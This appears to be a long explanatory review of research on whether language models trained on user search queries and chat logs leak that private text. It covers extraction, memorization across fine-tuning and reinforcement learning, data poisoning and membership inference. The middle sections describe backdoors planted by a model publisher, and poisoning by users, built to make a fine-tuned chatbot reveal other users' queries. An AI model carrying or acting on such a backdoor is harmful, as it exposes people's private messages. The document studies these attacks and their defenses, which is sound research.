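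The attack also requires more than an ordinary chatbot user has. The attacker must already have the text that comes before the secret (more than 100 tokens of it in these experiments) and must be able to see the model's token probabilities. Chen and Shokri tested open models on public text that contained nothing sensitive. The results varied widely with the kind of text. The model completed more than 40% of code passages exactly, while most passages from Hacker News, a discussion site, needed four to six corrections. People's messages to a chatbot probably resemble Hacker News posts more than code.

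### Why an outsider can't confirm a leaked query

Researchers could confirm the leaks from GPT-2, ChatGPT and the book experiments because other copies of the text existed. A private query usually has no public copy, so a leaked one is harder to confirm. Suppose a chatbot produced "marlow and pell carpets maternity tribunal" without prompting. If a web search found nothing, the phrase might be user 20817's query, or the model might have made it up. If the search found a news report about the case, the model might have learned the words from the report instead.

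Most search queries are also too short to meet the usual 50-token standard, and Cooper's note shows how shorter matches can mislead. It criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper which claimed that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The paper counted matches of as few as five words, pooled them over 100 outputs for each excerpt, and used prompts that contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction, but rejects the headline percentages. He helped establish the stricter standard, so he isn't a neutral judge, but readers can easily check his objection. The paper reports no comparison with text the models had not trained on, so nobody can tell how many of the short matches arose by chance or from the summaries.

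A short string can be good evidence of memorization if it is improbable enough. Nasr and colleagues recovered working web addresses containing random characters, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. Account numbers in a log might be just as improbable, but most queries are ordinary words in a plausible order.

The ChatGPT study counted only text that matched public data, so it could not have identified a private conversation even if the model had reproduced one. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found no match for 344 of them. Most of these were probably invented, but the method could not distinguish invented text from private text. The 10,000 confirmed passages therefore provide no evidence about whether ChatGPT had memorized its users' messages.

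The company that holds the log could check whether an output matches a logged query, as OpenAI did with training data for GPT-2, unless it had already deleted the raw text under its retention rules. The person who typed the query might recognize it, but someone else would probably see the output. Researchers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model on a log they hold and comparing its outputs with the original queries.

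## Do models trained on queries give the queries back?

Models reproduce some of the private text they are trained on, but most of the evidence comes from stand-ins for query logs, such as hospital letters, synthetic code and office emails. In these experiments, nobody tampered with the model before or during its training on the private text. Researchers recovered between almost none and about half of the text, depending largely on which stage of training included it.

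### Why fine-tuning differs from pre-training

The results of *Hubble* suggested that logged conversations may be especially exposed, because developers usually add them during fine-tuning, when the dataset is small and training is nearly over. OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, had 22.4 TB of pre-training text but only about 939,000 examples in its first fine-tuning stage. Developers may also train on the same fine-tuning set many times. In the hospital experiment described below, the researchers made 10 to 25 passes, so a sentence that occurred once in the records could affect the weights that many times.

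Other features of fine-tuning work against memorization. Developers often mask the user's words, and many train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) weigh the late timing of fine-tuning against the masking and leave open whether models memorize fine-tuning data more readily than pre-training data.

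### Letting a chat model write the user's message

The markers that chatbot software puts around each message usually first appear in fine-tuning, so models associate them with fine-tuning data. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B only the opening markers, up to the start of the user's turn, and let it continue. The model wrote a message like one a user might send, often followed by a reply. They repeated this a million times and searched the 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output.

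They first tried matching strings on 100,000 outputs. The usual score is

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

Researchers commonly count a text as approximately memorized if it scores above 0.9. By that rule, the model had memorized almost nothing. But one output that scored 0.70 repeated a mathematics question almost word for word, changing only some of the multiple-choice options and the layout of the solution.

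The researchers therefore switched to embeddings of the kind retrieval models use, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The mathematics question scored 0.986 on this measure. After inspecting samples by hand, they set the threshold at 0.95, and many more outputs passed. They conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data at least tenfold.

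Their main concern was a competitor who wants to copy a developer's training data, since a close paraphrase would serve that competitor as well as the exact text. They fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and judged its scores comparable to the original model's on seven of eight benchmarks.

However, a paraphrase may reveal nothing about a person. One output began "Emily was 54 inches tall last year" and compared her growth with her brother's. In the matching training example, Emily was 55 inches tall and had a sister. The pair scored 0.95. Another pair scored 0.97 because both texts gave the same instructions for rounding a list of numbers, though the lists were completely different. If a model trained on the insurance letter from the first section wrote about a daughter called Emma and her asthma medicine, the embedding score might be high, but the text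 would reveal nothing about Daniel. A text that kept his name, his illness and the family's rent arrears but changed everything else would be a leak, and might score lower. A privacy test would have to check whether the identifying details match, which neither score does.

Some of the matches may not reflect memorization. The average best score was 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 with only the marker that starts a document. Both prompts went to the same fine-tuned model, so the comparison doesn't show how often a model never trained on these examples would produce school mathematics just as close to them.

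Barbero and colleagues also don't say whether any of the 939,000 examples came from real users. The ones they print are mostly mathematics problems and other benchmark-style exercises. Examples came back more often if the training data held several versions of the same problem, or if similar text had appeared in earlier stages of training, and neither is true of one person's unusual query. The method also requires control over the markers, which users of commercial chatbots normally don't have.

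### Does masking the user's words protect them?

If the loss covers only the reply, the model should have no direct reason to learn the user's message. Barbero and colleagues nevertheless report finding training text that the model had memorized word for word although the mask excluded it from the loss. They suggest a mechanism. Training on a reply A to a query Q moves the weights in the direction that makes A more probable. The effect on the query is approximately

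change in log p(Q) ≈ η · (g_A · g_Q)

where η is the learning rate, g_A is the direction that most increases the probability of the reply given the query, and g_Q is the direction that most increases the probability of the query itself. If the two directions partly agree, their product is positive and the query becomes more probable too.

In a model with only two weights, if g_A is (0.3, 0.1) and g_Q is (0.2, −0.1), their dot product is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the logarithm of the query's probability by about 0.005. This effect is small, but training takes many steps. The two gradients seem likely to agree when the reply repeats the query's wording, as an appeal letter does.

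This derivation shows that masked text can leak into the weights, but other explanations remain possible for OLMo 2. For example, some questions may also have appeared unmasked in its pre-training data.

Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good replies, gives somewhat cleaner evidence. Developers trained Open-Reasoner-Zero from the base model Qwen 2.5 by rewarding correct answers to questions. They did not reward it for predicting the questions. Barbero and colleagues still got it to produce some of them verbatim, and found that many were more probable under Open-Reasoner-Zero than under Qwen 2.5. The probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. At that rate, a person would need about 69,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing such a question. The researchers have no firm explanation for the increase. They also didn't train a model on the same data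 with and without a mask, so their results don't show how much protection masking provides.

### Personal details that the task doesn't need

People often give a chatbot details that the reply never uses. For example, someone might paste in a chain of emails and ask for a summary without names. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model retains names that appear only in its inputs.

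The researchers fine-tuned models on three sets of documents, each with its own task. The models had to sort about 30,000 synthetic financial texts in seven languages by type and extract facts about tumors from 2,553 German pathology reports. The largest real set held 26,306 German hospital discharge letters, from which the models had to write the follow-up plan. The researchers masked personal details in the plans so that the models would not be trained to produce them.

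To test for leaks, the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and let it write up to 25 more. In a version that made the attack easier, they also supplied the name's first letter. They ran the same test on the untuned model, which had never trained on these documents.

The increase from fine-tuning was small. On the financial texts, the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) completed 10.0% of the personal details before fine-tuning and 11.3% after. On the pathology reports, it completed no names before or after under greedy decoding. On the discharge letters, it completed one name before and one after. When the first letter of each name was supplied, the number completed in the discharge letters rose from 25 to 91 in the main run, but only to between 29 and 36 in four repeat runs with different random seeds. The number of distinct names was 15 before fine-tuning and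 between 12 and 15 after. The untuned model presumably got its 25 from common names and hints in the discharge letters.

The researchers also counted every output that matched any name in the records, whether or not it belonged at that point. The totals are alarming but are weak evidence of memorization, because the untuned model produced almost as many matches (9,638) as the fine-tuned one (9,835 on average). When the researchers asked the models to "recover" confidential text, the total rose to about 49,000 for both.

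There is better evidence that fine-tuning had some effect, since the fine-tuned model gave the real names in the letters much higher probabilities than the untuned model did. Part of the increase may come from learning how hospital letters are written rather than from memorizing the names. Comparing names from the training letters with names from letters left out of training would help separate the two effects.

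A name that occurred 100 more times in the hospital letters appeared only about five more times in the outputs, and the number of occurrences explained less than a quarter of the variation. Names in letterheads were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. Pre-training studies that found a strong effect of repetition counted repeated passages, whereas a surname can recur in hundreds of different sentences, so the results may not conflict. The hospital count also included correct guesses of common names.

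Larger models generally completed more names, often even before fine-tuning. When given the first letter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed 83 names before fine-tuning and 48 after, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 90 to 70. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 40 to 57. Repeat runs of the smallest model varied so much that single runs can't establish a trend.

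Earlier work found that models memorize more when trained to write text than when trained to classify it, but here the classification task had the highest leak rate. The comparison is weak because each task used different documents, and the synthetic financial texts contained placeholder names such as "John Doe".

The researchers compared four defenses. Differential privacy limits each record's effect on training and adds random noise. Unlearning trains the finished model to make selected names less probable, and regularization applies a similar penalty during fine-tuning. Preference training shows the model pairs of texts and teaches it to prefer the one with the names masked. The table gives results for the smallest Llama model on the discharge letters, with the first letter supplied. Results are averages over five runs, or three for differential privacy, except for the untuned model's,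 which is not an average.

| Training | Correct names completed | Matches with any name in the records | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 9,638 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 9,835 | 0.719 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 7,013 | 0.701 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 | 10,066 | 0.700 |
| Preference training | 31.0 | 6,930 | 0.721 |

Differential privacy achieved the best reduction in correct names, about 40%, which Szep and colleagues describe as leaving substantial room for improvement. It removed nearly all of the increase from tuning, though, because the untuned model already completed 25 names. Regularization raised the count to 6,841 in its one run. On the 8-billion-parameter model, preference training worked best, cutting the count from 48 to 3 with a modest loss in task performance, while differential privacy left it at 50.

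The paper doesn't state whether the loss covered the input documents or only the answers, which limits what we can conclude about chat logs. If it covered the documents, the model was trained directly to predict the names, and the low leak rates are fairly reassuring. If it covered only the answers, we can infer little from those rates about a model trained to predict users' words.

### From user feedback to the finished chatbot

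A thumbs-up can enter training in several ways. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) followed the same data through the different stages of training. They mainly used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, and 6,554 synthetic Python programs. They planted 100 invented file paths in part of the data. The paths looked personal, and one contained the name Megan Collins. Each path appeared in about 15 programs.

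A passage counted as memorized if the trained model's output was within 10% of the original by edit distance and the output of a control model, which had not trained on these programs, was not. This test is a version of counterfactual memorization that takes less compute, and it excludes code that any competent model would write.

In their first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model directly on the programs and then applied reinforcement learning with other data. The second stage maximizes

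average reward − α · KL(new model, fine-tuned model)

where KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned one. A large α keeps the model close to its starting point, along with whatever it has memorized. Fine-tuning had left it with 319 memorized passages, and between 43% and 47% of them survived reinforcement learning at every α tested. (The paper's abstract says that the majority survive, which these figures contradict.) The file paths depended much more on α. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of completions. With α at 0.5 the rate stayed the same, at 0.1 it fell to 46.8%, and at 0.005 it fell to 12.6%.

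In the next experiment, the researchers left the programs out of fine-tuning and used them to train the reward model, which scores the chatbot's outputs. They also took the prompts for reinforcement learning from the programs, but discarded the passages that completed those prompts. The final model memorized 0.9% of the ordinary passages, compared with 17.6% when they fine-tuned on them directly. For the file paths, the figures were 0% and 50%. This is probably because the reward model passes on only a score, which carries very little information about wording. Weakening the KL penalty did not produce leaks, although in one run it made the model answer everything with "#", which opens a comment in Python. Comments made up nearly half the lines in the data, and the reward model had apparently learned to score them highly.

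Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Pappu and colleagues tested one such method, IPO, on two Gemma models, which memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the ordinary passages. These rates are close to the one for direct fine-tuning, though the comparison isn't exact because the models differed. The file paths leaked in only 0.6% of cases. Preference training protected the names in the hospital experiment because they appeared in the rejected texts. If a developer treats a user's private text as the preferred version, this kind of training can reinforce that text.

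The test on prompts is the most relevant to queries, because a user's message is the prompt in a chatbot's training. After 70 passes of reinforcement learning, the model could complete fewer than 0.5% of the prompts from their first 50 tokens. The rate stayed below 1% with a larger model and with two natural-language datasets. These low rates are compatible with the copied questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero, since even 0.5% of a large dataset is many prompts. Memorization of prompts rose as the KL penalty weakened, and Barbero and colleagues cite Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers as an example of dropping that penalty entirely. The test required prompts of at least 100 tokens, so it does not show whether models memorize short search queries.

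Pappu and colleagues conclude that developers could include user data in reward-model training at low risk. They worked at Google and Google DeepMind, which stand to benefit from that conclusion, but the gap between 17.6% and 0.9% is large. Their result comes mostly from synthetic code, so it is uncertain how well it applies to personal conversations. OpenAI says it may train on an entire conversation after a user clicks thumbs-up, and the risk depends heavily on which of these methods it uses.

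### Can later training bring old data back?

Companies keep training their models, and customers fine-tune them. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this further training can restore information that a model no longer gives when asked. They trained models on 3,000 names paired with email addresses from the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia text. Afterwards, GPT-2 Medium could give the correct email address for 42 of 100 test names.

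The researchers then had this model guess addresses and fine-tuned it on its 50 most probable guesses. After this, it supplied an average of 63 of the 100 addresses. They applied the same adapters to a similar model that had never trained on the test addresses, and it stayed at 13. The improvement therefore depended on what the first model had learned earlier. Across six models, the gain ranged from 6 to 21 addresses. GPT-2 Medium still supplied 57 when the fine-tuning used only invented people and none of the correct answers.

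The addresses were unusually easy to reconstruct because the researchers had built each name from its address, turning "alice.smith" into "Alice Smith". When they replaced the addresses with random 12-character strings, the model reproduced 95% of them at first, 1% after the Wikipedia training, and still 1% after the attack. The attack also had almost no effect on models trained specifically to forget the addresses. These results don't show whether the attack could also recover an unusual query, which is less predictable than an address built from a name but more predictable than a random string.

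Li and colleagues' experiments support a narrower claim than their warning that "routine model customization can reawaken latent privacy risks". The attacker had the model's weights and fine-tuned it on the same task, supplying an address for a name. When the guesses came from a generic question without the person's name, recovery stayed at 41. The experiment included one ordinary round of later training, on Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to recover. A company that later fine-tunes the model on its own customer directory might unintentionally have the same effect as the attacker, but the experiment didn't test that.

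### Which training routes expose queries most

The risk of extraction may depend more on the size of the dataset and the number of training passes than on whether the product is a search box or a chatbot. A model trained to complete queries is probably the most vulnerable, because every word of a query counts toward the loss and strangers can then type the beginnings. But Google's Smart Compose, trained with the same kind of objective on a billion sequences, showed negligible exposure for rare canaries. When a small firm makes 20 passes over a few thousand support chats, each customer's message is a much larger share of the training text.

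For chatbots, fine-tuning directly on conversations looks riskier than using them to train a reward model. Masking the user's message during fine-tuning probably helps, but it doesn't protect private details that the reply repeats. Direct preference training has the same weakness if the preferred reply contains such details.

None of these experiments measured the leak rate for a real search log or consumer chatbot log. The hospital letters were real, but they came from one orthopedics department and followed a standard form, unlike the short, varied queries in a search log. Measuring the risk would require training models on such a log with and without the mask, counting the distinct people whose details each model reveals, and comparing those counts with the count for a model that never trained on the log. Outsiders rarely have the data for this, but a provider does, and it could also insert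 canaries into its own training runs.

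## Can a malicious participant increase the leak?

Someone who takes part in training can make a model reveal more of other people's text, though estimates of how much more differ widely. For models trained on user logs, two participants matter most, and neither needs to see the log. One is the supplier of the base model, which a developer downloads and fine-tunes on private conversations. The other is a user whose messages enter the training log.

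### A supplier who prepares the model in advance

Many firms build chatbots by fine-tuning a free published model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, showed how a dishonest publisher could exploit this. Before release, the publisher trains the model to answer a secret instruction with exact queries from the publisher's own dataset. This kind of hidden behavior is called a backdoor. A firm then fine-tunes the model on private data and offers the resulting chatbot to the public. When the publisher gives the chatbot the secret instruction, the chatbot produces the firm's queries instead of the publisher's.

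This works because the backdoor doesn't tie the instruction to particular texts. Fine-tuning teaches a model what users' messages look like, but outsiders normally see only its replies. The backdoor lets the model write a user's message as its reply. In one test, researchers compared the words that followed "Please". When the model wrote in the user's turn, the next word was "give" 30% of the time and "provide" 16%. The tampered model's replies were close, at 32% and 17%, while an untampered model's replies mostly used "give" (42%) and "tell" (12%).

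The researchers fine-tuned four Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, each on 5,000 queries from either Dolly, a public set of general instructions, or a public finance dataset. Fewer than 1% of these queries also occurred in the publisher's data. The attacker asks the model for queries that begin with a given word, and common opening words are easy to guess. The 50 most frequent opening words covered 88.5% of the Dolly queries and 96.4% of the finance queries. With guessed words and 2,000 outputs for each, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the queries exactly. It recovered up to 94.9% in an ideal case, where the attacker knew the real opening words and how many queries began with each, and drew 200 outputs per query, about a million in total.

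The attack also recovered some queries from untampered models. On Dolly, it recovered 39.6% of the queries from a tampered 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the untampered version, the paper reports 9.1% in one table and 5.0% in another, so the backdoor accounts for most of the leak by either figure.

An opening word that few attackers would guess, such as "sertraline" in "sertraline while breastfeeding", gives a query little protection, because a version of the backdoor that didn't use opening words recovered 41.3% of the Dolly queries.

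### What stops a tampered model

The attack depends on the developer including users' words in the loss, which is the default in at least one widely used training library. Zhang and colleagues scored each output against the closest query:

match = 2 × (tokens shared from the start) / (tokens in the query + tokens in the output)

If a 12-token query and a 12-token output agree on their first six tokens, the match is 50%. When the loss included the query, the best of ten outputs from the tampered Qwen model had an average match of 63.5%. Masking the query reduced this to 14.3%, below the 27.4% for an untampered model trained without the mask. Some of that 14.3% is automatic because the attacker supplies the first word.

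Zhang and colleagues also tried several defenses that developers might use against a model they don't trust:

- **Asking the model for its training queries.** A request worded similarly to the secret instruction recovered 26.7% of the queries from the tampered model and 4.6% from an untampered one, which would alert a careful developer. But when the publisher used a meaningless string as the secret instruction, an ordinary request recovered only 6.2%, while the secret string still recovered 35.9%.
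- **Training for longer.** More passes over the private data made the leak worse, because the model memorized the data better and the backdoor survived.
- **Differential privacy.** This reduced the average match from 50.9% to about 1%, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. The hospital-letter experiment in the previous section lost much less accuracy under differential privacy, so this cost may not apply to other tasks.

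Work on other backdoors gives similar reasons for pessimism. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that backdoors that make AI agents misbehave survived fine-tuning on clean data. A detector that compared the weights before and after fine-tuning caught every malicious case, but also flagged 97% of the harmless cases in one benchmark and all of them in another.

Zhang and colleagues suggested filtering training data out of a model's outputs, but they did not test this. The firm holds the original queries, so it could block replies that match them. It could also notice one customer sending hundreds of thousands of nearly identical requests.

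Furukawa and Oprea (2026) later tried to reproduce the attack on four models and three datasets in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, and found a much smaller leak. In six of the twelve combinations, the tampered model revealed fewer queries than an honest one. On the finance dataset that Zhang and colleagues had used, the tampered Qwen model with 7 billion parameters revealed 1.04% of the queries and the honest one 2.22%. Furukawa and Oprea accepted near matches, which should have raised the figures. However, they drew far fewer outputs, made three training passes instead of five, and were comparing the attack with one of their own. The 76.3% is therefore what a determined supplier can achieve in favorable conditions, not a typical rate.

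### A user who contributes to the log

Researchers had considered malicious users well before this. *Combing for Credentials* (2022) examined a system that learns from everyone's conversations to suggest short replies to messages. Login details often follow a predictable pattern, such as a label and then a code. A malicious user who adds messages with the same pattern can make the model more likely to reveal the details other people typed. The attack extracted 17 of 100 simulated logins, although the developer had tried to remove sensitive details from the data. In *Teach LLMs to Phish* (2024), Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues reported that a few dozen harmless-looking sentences were enough to extract details such as credit card numbers at least 10% of the time, and sometimes 50%. Furukawa and Oprea describe this as poisoning a model's pre-training data (adding examples designed to change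 its behavior) so that it leaks more from later fine-tuning.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that also targets secrets with a known format. The attacker adds training examples that make wrong values, such as other social security numbers, less probable. The real number then ranks above the alternatives, as a canary with high exposure does. The attack leaked up to 86% of the secrets when the attacker could only contribute data. But the attacker needs a substitute model with the same architecture as the target and must know the form in which the secret appears, and few people's chatbot messages follow a set form.

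Al Mamun and colleagues found that differentially private training stopped the model from writing out the secret. They claim that an attacker who can measure the model's loss on each candidate secret can still identify the right one. A valid privacy guarantee covers that test too, so if the claim is correct, the guarantee was probably too weak to protect the secret.

Furukawa and Oprea's attack aims to recover as many of other users' questions as possible, rather than a particular secret, and the attacker needs to know only the general subject of the training data. The attacker contributes ordinary questions with answers, plus exchanges in which someone requests a question on a topic and receives one of those questions. From these, the model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including other people's. The attacker then requests questions on many topics,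 concentrating on those where the outputs would be least probable under a model that never trained on the data.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on 5,040 honest examples from each of two public datasets. OpenMathInstruct contains mathematics questions, and AceReason contains mathematics and coding questions. The table gives the percentage of other users' questions that each model revealed almost word for word. The last column covers attackers who control only their prompts and who used the default of 100 poisoned examples, not 50.

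| Dataset and model | Before fine-tuning | Honest fine-tuning | 50 poisoned examples | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 1.84 | 4.55 | 2.96 |
| OpenMathInstruct, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 2.31 | 2.79 | 2.50 |
| OpenMathInstruct, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04 | 2.38 | 8.84 | 3.49 |
| OpenMathInstruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.46 | 1.85 | 3.15 | 2.75 |
| AceReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 1.86 |
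| AceReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 1.90 | 5.85 | 2.14 |
| AceReason, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.26 | 1.84 | 2.28 | 2.76 |
| AceReason, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.26 | 1.21 | 5.97 | 1.87 |

For Qwen2.5-14B on OpenMathInstruct, 50 poisoned examples raised the number of revealed questions from about 120 to about 445. The effect was small in several other cases, and in one case the rate fell. The low rates before fine-tuning suggest that general knowledge of mathematics questions explains few of the matches.

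Furukawa and Oprea used a loose standard for "almost word for word" matches, requiring a string similarity above 0.80 for OpenMathInstruct and 0.75 for AceReason instead of the usual 0.9. One of the matches they print changes the content of a worked example.

An attacker can recover more by collecting more outputs. With 100 poisoned examples, collecting ten times as many outputs raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on OpenMathInstruct from 6.48% to 19.31%. Adding honest data had little effect. With the number of poisoned examples fixed at 100, the same model's rate stayed between 6.48% and 7.51% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

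### When the attacker controls only prompts

A user of a hosted chatbot can't write its replies. To poison the log, the user has to ask the chatbot for a question on some topic, then submit that question in a separate conversation to get an answer. This weaker, prompt-only attack increased the leak in all eight combinations, but by at most 1.12 percentage points. Some of the increases may be noise. For Llama on OpenMathInstruct with 100 directly submitted examples, the paper reports a leak of 2.77% in one table and 3.18% in another, and that gap is larger than the increase from the prompt-only attack on that model.

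Users may have more influence if the developer also trains on their ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user could insert false facts into a model for all its users, using only prompts and votes. A chatbot's replies vary, so the user can wait for one that contains the false fact and vote for it. The researchers did not test whether this also increases leaks of other users' text.

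### Loss on replies only

Furukawa and Oprea also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on both datasets with and without a mask on the questions, a comparison missing from the studies in the previous section. After honest fine-tuning, the mask removed about 50% to 70% of the increase in the leak rate over its level before fine-tuning. Masked questions therefore still leak, as Barbero and colleagues had argued, but much less.

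The mask was even more effective against poisoning. With 100 poisoned examples, it reduced the rate from 6.07% to 0.77% for Llama on AceReason, and from 6.48% to 1.70% for Qwen on OpenMathInstruct. The mask excludes other users' questions from the loss, but the attacker's questions still count because they appear as replies. Poisoning a masked model raised its near-verbatim rate in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, by no more than about half a percentage point. Developers lose little by masking if they need a chatbot and don't need it to predict users' queries.

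### Filters for poisoned examples

Developers could also try to remove the poisoned examples before training. Furukawa and Oprea tested three programs that look for unusual text and one language model that judged each example's relevance and safety. They scored each filter by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags):

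F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best filter caught 39% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. The language model caught only 4% of the poisoned examples. Poisoned examples are hard to spot individually because they contain sensible questions on the right subject.

None of these filters was built to stop this attack. Because the attacker submits each question as both a query and a reply, a developer could search for replies that also occur as queries elsewhere in the log. The researchers did not test this defense, and an attacker might get around it by rewording one copy.

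### How realistic the attacks are

Both main studies used public instructions or mathematics and coding problems instead of private logs. The finance dataset was the closest to ordinary user questions, with queries averaging 12 tokens, compared with 64 for OpenMathInstruct and 170 for AceReason. Furukawa and Oprea's attack performed worst on the finance dataset, where it increased the leak from Llama and Mistral but reduced the number of queries extracted from both Qwen models. The base models could already produce similar questions, which also makes matches on this dataset weaker evidence of memorization.

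The contributor in their main experiments had another advantage, because the poisoned questions came from the same dataset as the victims' questions. The recovered questions tended to resemble the poisoned ones. A stranger who knows only that a log contains employment questions is therefore less likely to recover the tribunal query about Marlow and Pell than a common question about maternity leave.

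The supplier attack mainly threatens firms that fine-tune models from publishers they have no reason to trust. Large chatbot providers usually train their own base models, so the contributor is the more relevant attacker for them. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that outsiders can often write to a developer's private training data, because developers curate it strictly. That objection is weaker for consumer chat logs, which outsiders write. But a provider may select only a small fraction of its chats for training, so the attacker can't be sure that any poisoned chats will be among them.

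Poisoning also makes apparent leaks harder to interpret. *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (2022) points out that a user could plant embarrassing text in the training data to discredit the provider. If the model later produced it, an outsider could not easily tell the planted text from a real user's message.

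## Can an attacker tell whose queries were used?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to find out whether a model trained on it. Suppose an employment advice service has fine-tuned a chatbot on its users' questions, and the managers of Marlow and Pell Carpets suspect that a former employee is preparing a claim. If the managers could confirm that "marlow and pell carpets maternity tribunal" was in the training data, they would learn that somebody had asked about suing the company, even if the chatbot never produced the phrase. In user inference, the attacker tries to find out whether the model trained on a particular person's text, using other things that person has written.

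### From a low loss to purpose-trained models

The simplest test flags a candidate text if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. As with the GPT-2 samples, a low loss is weak evidence on its own. A model might have a loss of 1.2 on the bus timetable query and 4.0 on the tribunal query. The test would flag the timetable query first, although its ordinary wording may fully explain the low loss.

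A reference model helps to correct for this. The attacker computes

score = loss under the reference model − loss under the target model

If the reference model's loss is 1.3 on the timetable query and 6.5 on the tribunal query, their scores are 0.1 and 2.5. The target model predicts the tribunal query far better than a similar model does, which suggests that the target model trained on that query.

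Other tests don't need a second model. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, as in the GPT-2 extraction attack. Another compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered copies. A third, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that a model gives unusual words higher probability in a text it was trained on.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, is much more expensive. Like the test for counterfactual memorization, it requires many models trained with and without the candidate text. The attacker gives them the same design as the target and trains each on a random half of a pool of similar texts, then compares the target's loss with the losses in both groups:

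score = p(target's loss | trained on the text) / p(target's loss | not trained on the text)

Suppose the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, centered on 2.0 for models that trained on the text and 2.9 for models that did not. If the target's loss is 2.2, the score is about 12, meaning that a loss of 2.2 is about 12 times as likely if the target trained on the text than if it did not. A score of 1 would be no evidence either way. In practice, the gap between the groups is usually much smaller.

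### How researchers score these attacks

To evaluate an attack, researchers run it on texts that the model trained on, called members, and on similar texts that it did not. They measure

true positive rate = members flagged / all members

false positive rate = non-members flagged / all non-members

A looser threshold raises both rates. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC, or AUC) summarizes the attack in one number, which equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. If two members score 3 and 5 and two non-members score 1 and 4, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

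The AUROC includes performance at loose thresholds, which produce too many false positives to be useful to someone who needs to be confident about a particular text. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, usually 1%. Random guessing would detect 1% of members at that false positive rate.

### Near-chance results on pre-trained models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran the five less compute-intensive tests on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The members came from the Pile's training set and the non-members from its test set. No test exceeded an AUROC of 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub, where the best score was about 0.72. On Wikipedia articles with the largest model, the loss test scored 0.516 and the reference test scored 0.579.

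Duan and colleagues give two explanations. First, these models make about one pass over an enormous dataset, so each document has little effect on the weights. The attacks worked better on other models that had made more passes over their data. Second, members and non-members share a lot of wording. In the average Wikipedia article from the test set, about a third of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data. When the researchers kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the loss test's AUROC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. But overlap can't explain everything, because the attacks worked best on GitHub code, where the overlap was greatest.

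Choosing a reference model was also hard. Its training text should be similar to the target model's but not the same, and most large models have trained on much of the same web text. Most of the reference models the researchers tried gave poor results.

Several earlier studies reported AUROCs above 0.7 on pre-trained models, but many of them used text written before the model's training cutoff as members and text written after it as non-members. This makes the test much easier, because newer text contains names, events and terms that are absent from the training data. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onward, more than three years after the members were collected. With the same model and attack, the reference test's AUROC against the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

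An auditor could easily make the same mistake with a chat log. Suppose the auditor compared chats from 2024, which the developer used for training, with chats from 2026, which it did not. A test could score well just by detecting references to newer products, but that wouldn't show that the model trained on any particular chat.

A negative result can also mislead. Duan and colleagues replaced about 5% of the tokens in copies of training texts with others of similar meaning. They set the threshold so that each attack flagged 10% of true non-members as members. The loss test flagged only about 2.5% of the altered copies, and the reference test flagged between 4% and about 8%. An attack could therefore classify a lightly reworded message as absent from the training data, even though the model had trained on the original with the same private facts.

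### Stronger attacks on the same kind of model

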